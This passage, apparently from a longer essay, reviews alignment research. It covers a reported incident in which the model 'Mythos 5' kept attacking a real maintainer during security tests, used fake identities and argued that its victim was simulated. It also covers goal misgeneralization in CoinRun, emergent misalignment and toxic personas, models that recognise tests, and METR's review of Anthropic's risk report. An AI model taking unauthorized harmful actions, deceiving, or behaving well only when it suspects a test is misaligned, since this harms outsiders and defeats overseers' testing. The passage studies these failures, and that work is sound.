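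Once it had about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. However, the clarifications had no visible effect on what it did. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in each of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate of continuing could be as low as 86%, but that would still leave a large gap between what it said and what it did.

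The researchers then added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is alarming, but the instruction changed its behavior far more than the facts had. Telling the model that it would hurt someone had mainly changed what it said.

A model whose conduct doesn't match its answers may have failed to apply what it knew, as in the frame problem, rather than weighed the harm and dismissed it. The answers and the conduct came from separate runs with the same starting point. Someone absorbed in a job may overlook a fact that they would mention at once if asked, and an agent with a crowded context may do the same. In most of the runs in which Mythos 5 attacked, as in those of most other models, the written reasoning contained no mention of possible real harm.

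In a general assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes acts recklessly in pursuit of a user's goals. It also reported that the model's internal activity indicated it is "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it carries them out.

The other is the pattern in its mistakes. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that he or she was simulated. It pointed to a file meant for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that the attack was acceptable, whereas random errors would have gone both ways. Mythos 5 also made these arguments more often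 than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

In 17% of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that a real exercise would never authorize an attack on an uninvolved stranger, so the maintainer could not be an uninvolved stranger. The premise is ethically sound, and a model that acted on it would have left the maintainer alone. Mythos 5 instead used it to conclude that there was nobody to harm.

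The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task. They acknowledge that their evidence about training is indirect. Most of what they know about the model's reasoning also comes from text the model wrote, which may not show how it reached its decisions.

### Anthropic's assessment and the newer models

*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic's own investigation, reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic considered the case about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository during a different test. In its review of that and similar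 incidents, Anthropic had already identified two recurring faults in its models, which disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to see how often each would try to complete an attack on an outsider. The table shows the results, with the main reason found in each model's reasoning when it held back.

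| Model | Tried to complete an attack | Main reason for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
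| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did far better. GPT-5.5 also has a perfect score, but mostly because it ran into difficulties, which is not a sign of good values. Newer models don't always do better. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models. However, it nearly always wrote that the results it saw were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real system.

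XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer Claude models improved. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of its runs, and the newer models did so much more often. A model that spares strangers only when it thinks it is being tested does not hold the value, even if it scores perfectly.

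Mythos 5.1 almost never tried to complete an attack in the 100 challenges, but in the replays, where it started from a summary of Mythos 5's half-finished attack, it often continued, even when it would say if asked that a real person would be harmed. So did every other model in the main comparison except Opus 5.5. XenoSpectrum summarizes a similar finding, that recognizing harm early made attacks less likely but models almost never stopped an attack once it had begun. A model's knowledge of right and wrong thus seems to affect whether it starts a harmful course of action more than whether it stops one.

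### Judging Loosemore and Haugeland

Loosemore was right about interpretation. Current models don't take "happy" to mean a dopamine level, and they usually notice when a literal reading of a request would be absurd, so the old stories about wish-granting machines are a poor guide to how these systems go wrong.

His conclusion doesn't follow, however. Mythos 5 could say what was wrong with attacking a stranger, and in the replays it attacked anyway. Loosemore could answer that its reasoning was full of invalid arguments, and that he had only ever spoken of far more intelligent machines. But his fourth step was that a machine with such a blind spot would blunder everywhere, and Mythos 5 was one of the most capable models of its time. Its bad arguments clustered where a true conclusion would have stopped it from finishing its task, which shows that a system can reason well about most things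 and still reason badly about whether it should stop. The claim that competence brings good conduct is therefore refuted for current models, though it remains untested for a vastly superior machine.

The incident supports the point that Yudkowsky and Bensinger needed, that a correct answer about values is weak evidence of what a system will do. It doesn't prove the broader orthogonality thesis, which covers all possible minds. Nor does it show that Mythos 5 was indifferent to people, since an explicit instruction stopped it most of the time and the innocent explanation for its silence about harm may be partly true.

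Haugeland's forecast about ordinary language has failed if the models have no stake in anything. He thought readers need a life of their own that can go well or badly, with room for shame and loss. Mythos 5 kept at its task through one obstacle after another, and one could call that giving a damn, but a protected piece of data on a simulated network is far from the kind of stake he had in mind.

His remaining claim is about conscious understanding, meaning what it is like to read the fable as someone who has lost a child or could lose one. No test of reading or behavior has settled it.

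## What good behaviour in new situations shows about a model's goals

Good conduct can mislead us about a model's goals, because a model with the wrong goal will do the right thing as long as both goals call for the same actions. Conduct still seems a safer guide than a model's answers about right and wrong, which in Mythos 5's case were a poor guide to what it did. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental examples of good conduct hiding a wrong goal. The best known uses a simple video game called CoinRun.

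### The coin at the end of the level

The player in CoinRun starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to play by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for reaching the coin. A program generated levels with different layouts, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a route. But in every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

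The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped over the obstacles, so its skill had carried over to the new levels. But it generally ignored the coin, which was its intended goal, and ran on to the end of the level.

*CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a player heading for the end of a level often runs into the coin by accident. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

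Langosco and colleagues tested what the agent was heading for by building levels with an end wall that it could pass through. It ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so it seems to have learned to go right, not to go to the wall. A second part of the agent estimated how much reward to expect, and that estimate was highest just before the wall, so the same training had produced a different mistake in each part.

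CoinRun is a counterexample to the claim that competence in new situations reveals good values. Running to the right can count as the agent's goal even if the agent didn't care about anything. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path: that it was heading for a particular place, or that it was a mechanism with no aim. In a small grid world, they put the probability of an aim at 99.99% for an agent that walked to where the goal used to be, and at about 7% for one that had memorized a single route and got lost when it started elsewhere.

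### Why training could not tell the goals apart

Write R for the intended reward, for reaching the coin, and R′ for a reward for reaching the end of the level. In every training level the coin is at the end, so whatever the agent does,

R = R′

The training program adjusts the weights using only the reward. Someone who wanted an agent that runs to the end could have used the same levels and rewards, and would have got the same network. A perfect training score is therefore equally good evidence for either goal, reaching the coin or reaching the end, and another million levels of the same kind would not show which one the agent has. The goal it learns depends on which is easier for the network to pick up, and running to the right doesn't require recognising a coin.

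Sometimes it is unclear which behaviour would be a mistake. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so whether this choice was a mistake depends on which of the two the developers wanted.

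In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go after moved coins far more reliably. R and R′ differ on those levels, so an agent that ran past the coin lost reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the training coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins placed anywhere.

Mazes needed more variety, because an agent trained with cheese in the top right corner kept heading there until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area. Both fixes also depended on someone suspecting that position was the problem. The developers of a language model would have to guess which of countless features of its training it might have learned to pursue instead of the goal they intended.

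### Bad advice that spread

A model can also learn something much broader than the training examples seem to teach. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their work in 2026.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and looked for its cause. They fine-tuned models on insecure code and on sets of 6,000 questions with bad answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked the models 44 unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money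 quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

| Training | Effect on unrelated questions |
| --- | --- |
| Correct code or advice | No broad misalignment |
| Insecure code or incorrect advice | Broad misalignment |
| Incorrect advice, to a model without safety training | Broad misalignment |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards incorrect answers | Broad misalignment |
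| A mixture of correct and incorrect answers | Depends on the share of incorrect ones |
| Real coding tasks on which the model learned to cheat | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
| Insecure code, then 200 harmless examples | Misalignment gone |

Fine-tuning on correct answers didn't cause the problem, so fine-tuning alone isn't the cause. The bad examples also don't merely weaken safety training and expose what was underneath, because the model without safety training became broadly malicious only after it was trained on the bad advice. Before that, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas.

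The reinforcement learning result is the most informative. A written example of bad advice can also carry a malicious tone, which a model might copy. A reward is just a number and has no tone to copy, so the model must have found the broader pattern in what it had already learned.

Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong ones. This may be partly because the obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, and models trained on them gave more absurd replies, which the researchers did not count as misaligned. The result is still a concern for developers, because subtle errors are the ones they are most likely to miss in their data.

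### Personas

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many components, in this case 2.1 million, only a few of which are active at a time. They picked the 1,000 components whose activity had risen most after the bad training, then strengthened each in turn in the original model and read what it wrote.

Ten components strongly affected misalignment in both directions. The researchers named the strongest one the "toxic persona". Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o made the model behave maliciously, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave well. Some reasoning models wrote, while working out an answer, that they were taking on a "bad boy" persona.

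This makes emergent misalignment look a lot like CoinRun. Examples of bad car advice could teach a language model either to give bad advice about cars or, more broadly, to write as a bad character would, since both lessons produce the training answers. The broader lesson may take less adjustment because the model has already learned from its earlier training text to imitate many sorts of people.

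Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar components in four open models. Strengthening a single component made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and intervening in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these components and found stories about villains and domination. Such stories are a plausible origin for the components, but confirming this would require training a model without them and seeing whether the effect disappeared.

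Researchers can also turn a trait up or down without knowing what it consists of. Qureshi makes this point in a summary of an interview with the alignment researcher Owain Evans, whose work on persona vectors adjusts traits such as sycophancy in a similar way. The method lets researchers influence malicious behaviour, but it does not explain the model's whole idea of evil.

These results give reason for both hope and worry. If dispositions spread as a whole, a model that has learned to be honest and considerate in ordinary work may stay that way in situations nobody trained it for. Repair also seems easy, since even harmless examples unrelated to alignment worked. But a small amount of bad data can spoil a model just as easily, and someone who checked only its answers about cars would badly underestimate the damage.

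Wang and colleagues could sometimes detect the toxic persona inside a model before its answers to their questions showed anything wrong, which would be a useful early warning. This check wouldn't catch everything, because cheating on real coding tasks made a model more deceptive without making it generally malicious.

### Teaching the reasons behind rules

Some developers try to make a model's good dispositions carry over to new situations by teaching it why a rule exists. For example, a rule against deleting patients from a waiting list doesn't cover marking them as already treated, but the reason for the rule, that the patients would lose their care, applies to both.

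The evidence that this works is mixed. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a written set of principles against deception before it acted. In tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert misbehaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote that it was being tested, and the researchers showed that believing this made it behave better, so they could not say how much of the improvement came from the principles.

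Another approach is to train the model on documents about how AI systems behave, at an earlier stage. In January 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues reported that adding stories of well-behaved AI to a small model's training text cut its misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested such documents in midtraining, the stage between the main training on text and the later fine-tuning. Documents about aligned and misaligned AI pushed the model in different directions on questions close to the training material, but the gap closed as the questions moved further away. In realistic conversations and agent tasks, models trained on the good and bad documents scored about the same.

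None of these experiments isolates the effect of giving a model the reasons for its rules. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of a model on the same rules, give the reasons to only one, and compare them on cases that the rules don't mention.

### Does alignment or capability generalize further?

Nate Soares expects any such success to be temporary. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system becomes able to master fields far outside its training but its good behaviour does not carry over.

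In his main argument, Soares says that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons share a simple structure, just as arithmetic is the same whether you are counting apples or people. He calls this pull towards accurate thinking an attractor well. That structure doesn't determine what a system uses its thinking for, and he sees no comparable pull towards the goals its developers want. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that is wrong about where the enemies are soon dies, but one that is wrong about the coin can still run to the end of every level.

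Soares imagines a company that trains its AI to accept being switched off in video games, avoid stripping the landscape in Minecraft and answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the system becomes much more capable and can work out that staying switched on would help with almost anything it is trying to do, and this new ability works against the restraint it learned in the games.

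*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* supports Soares with the related argument that training favours simple patterns, and that this helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps "acting aligned". On this view, the danger is not that the AI will misunderstand what its supervisors want.

Beren Millidge argued the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). The argument is that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Millidge's first piece of evidence is that reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training, are often much smaller and easier to train than the abilities they guide. Some are only a single layer on top of the main network.

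But that layer can be small only because the network beneath it has already done most of the processing needed to understand the text. Millidge's evidence suggests that a capable model will be able to judge outcomes well. It doesn't show that those judgments will control what the model does, which is what Soares's argument is about.

The persona results are awkward for both of them. Soares saw nothing that would pull a model's dispositions together, but something does seem to, since a few hundred examples can change a whole cluster of traits at once. Unfortunately, it pulls models towards villainous personas as readily as towards helpful ones.

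Soares conceded that his doubters may remain unconvinced until it is too late, because he expects little further warning. He also said in advance that a model's skill at moral questions would not count against his view. He would change his mind if researchers understood intelligence better, or if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp turn, though he couldn't specify the thresholds. Since then, models have gone well beyond their training in mathematics, and their good behaviour has not generally collapsed. I think this is modest evidence against his view. It would be stronger if he had said how capable a system must be before the turn comes.

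*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* tries to reconcile the two positions and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous the system is. Millidge's case is stronger for a system that people supervise closely, because their judgments can keep correcting its behaviour. The review reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

### Honesty and "schmonesty"

In a 2025 essay about Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a middle position. He was about to start work at Anthropic, and wrote that he was speaking only for himself. He accepts that training may leave a model with strange motives that merely happen to produce good behaviour, but he doesn't think this makes disaster likely, because a model's motives don't have to be exactly right.

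Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour throughout training. The second AI has misgeneralized, in a sense, but it is dangerous only if the two concepts lead to different behaviour in a situation it will actually face and where it could do serious harm. Similarly, we can trust two honest people with our money even if they disagree about far-fetched cases.

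How accurate an AI's concept needs to be depends on how the AI uses it. An image classifier can recognise nearly all the cats in its input even if its concept of a cat is a bit odd. But if we searched for the image it rates as most catlike, we might get something that isn't a cat. Carlsmith wants the AI to use honesty as a filter that rules out dishonest actions, rather than as a quantity to maximise, because a filter can tolerate some error.

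He also thinks that Soares and Yudkowsky give too little credit to current models' good behaviour. Language models learn human concepts such as honesty early in their training, whereas evolution could not have aimed our motives at having descendants, because our ancestors had no such concept. People who treat each strange incident as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many new situations in which models behave well. As a matter of probability, this must be right, because if a failure would have made us more worried, a success has to make us less worried, though perhaps only slightly.

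Carlsmith admits that filters have problems of their own. An AI that pursues an ambitious goal but is barred from lying will look for a harmful route that doesn't involve lying. The motive against lying also has to be strong enough to prevent lying even when it would be very useful, but not so strong that the AI becomes too cautious to be of any use. This part of his argument also doesn't cover models that behave well to mislead their testers. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in systems smarter than people. His case seems strongest for models of intermediate ability, which is also where he most wants to apply it.

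### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model completes 3,000 independent trials without once misbehaving. Its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the record, we ask which p would leave a 5% chance of 3,000 clean trials:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05

p ≈ 0.001

So we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A model at that limit would still misbehave about 1,000 times in a million tasks.

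The trials also have to be independent. If the testers wrote 30 scenarios and made 100 small variations of each, all the variations of a scenario may succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 3,000 trials count as only 30, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 10%.

More importantly, the calculation covers only tasks drawn from the same distribution as the trials. An agent with a perfect record on 3,000 ordinary levels of CoinRun would still run past a coin that had been moved. If 1% of a model's real work is unlike anything in the tests, the model could still fail on all of that 1% after a perfect test record. No number of clean trials on office work could have ruled out the unauthorized actions that Anthropic investigated after the AI Security Institute's July tests.

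We can also ask how much a success should change our minds about a model's goal. This calls for the same kind of ratio as for evidence of understanding. Imagine a CoinRun agent that is equally likely to be after the coin or the end of the level. For simplicity, a coin-seeker always gets the coin. An end-seeker gets a moved coin 60% of the time, about the rate in the 2023 experiment. After one success, the probability that the agent is after the coin is

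1 ÷ (1 + 0.6) = 62.5%

Now suppose the testers move the coin only slightly, so that an end-seeker still gets it 99% of the time. The same success gives

1 ÷ (1 + 0.99) = 50.3%

which is hardly any better than the 50% we started with. What matters is whether an agent with the wrong goal would have failed.

The same arithmetic applies when we ask whether a language model is aligned or misaligned. In the table, we again start from even odds, and every model has passed all its tests so far. In the last column, half of the misaligned models recognise and pass every test, and the other half pass 60% of the time.

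| Tests passed | Misaligned models pass 60% | Misaligned models pass 99% | Half of them recognise every test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62.5% | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 52.5% | 66.5% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73.2% | 66.7% |

Even an insensitive test becomes informative if we can repeat it independently. In the last column, however, more testing soon stops helping, and our confidence can never rise above two thirds, because the tests rule out only the misaligned models that don't recognise them as tests.

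### Models that recognise tests

Anthropic looks for this kind of recognition in its own models. An investigator uses tools for reading a model's internal activity to review records of the model's behaviour in an audit, and a judge model scores each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced one of its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

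cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little idea of how the model's choices changed. We might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test, as o3 did. But a model can also behave worse, if it decides that nothing in front of it is real and nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra may have done this in the simulated attacks.

Throwing out the affected trials would not solve the problem, because the remaining trials may be of a different kind. A model is probably most suspicious when it gets a dramatic opportunity to do harm, so the trials left over would tend to be the dull ones. The smaller sample would matter less, since if 43% of 3,000 clean trials were affected, 1,710 would remain, and the limit on the failure rate would rise only from 0.1% to about 0.18%. It would be better to suppress the internal signs of suspicion, rerun the same tests and see what changes.

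Testers can also make their tests more like ordinary use. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026) cites a method that OpenAI described in June 2026, which simulates a model's deployment before release to predict how often the model will misbehave. The predictions were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5, but the method could not measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. A service that handles a billion messages a day could produce 5,000 such failures in that time that the method could not predict.

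### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic made this kind of inference about its own models in August 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The argument relies on the company's experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, and its alignment tests. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* reads part of this argument as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. That can be good reasoning if the tests would probably have found the problem had it existed. But Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

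METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

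The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it, although METR says Anthropic removed nothing and the conclusions did not change.

METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to their alignment training or the safeguards around them. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe won't cause one whatever its goals, so this argument doesn't require knowing them. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable. Once it no longer holds, Anthropic will need much stronger safeguards, or tests that a capable model with the wrong goals would probably fail.
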